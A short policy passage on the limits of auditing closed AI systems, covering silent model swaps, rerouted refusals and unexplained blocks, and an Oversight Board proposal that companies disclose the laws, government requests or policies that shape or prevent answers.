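The results of testing a closed system apply only to the model that answered, and the auditor may not know which model that was. A company can update a model overnight, or pass a refused request to another model without telling the user. The tests also reveal little about why the company blocked the content.

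The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a government request or a company policy has shaped or prevented an answer, and to name the restriction. That would answer many of these questions for blocks that a company knows about and is willing to disclose. Auditors would still need to look for patterns of withholding that a model learned from its training data without the company noticing.
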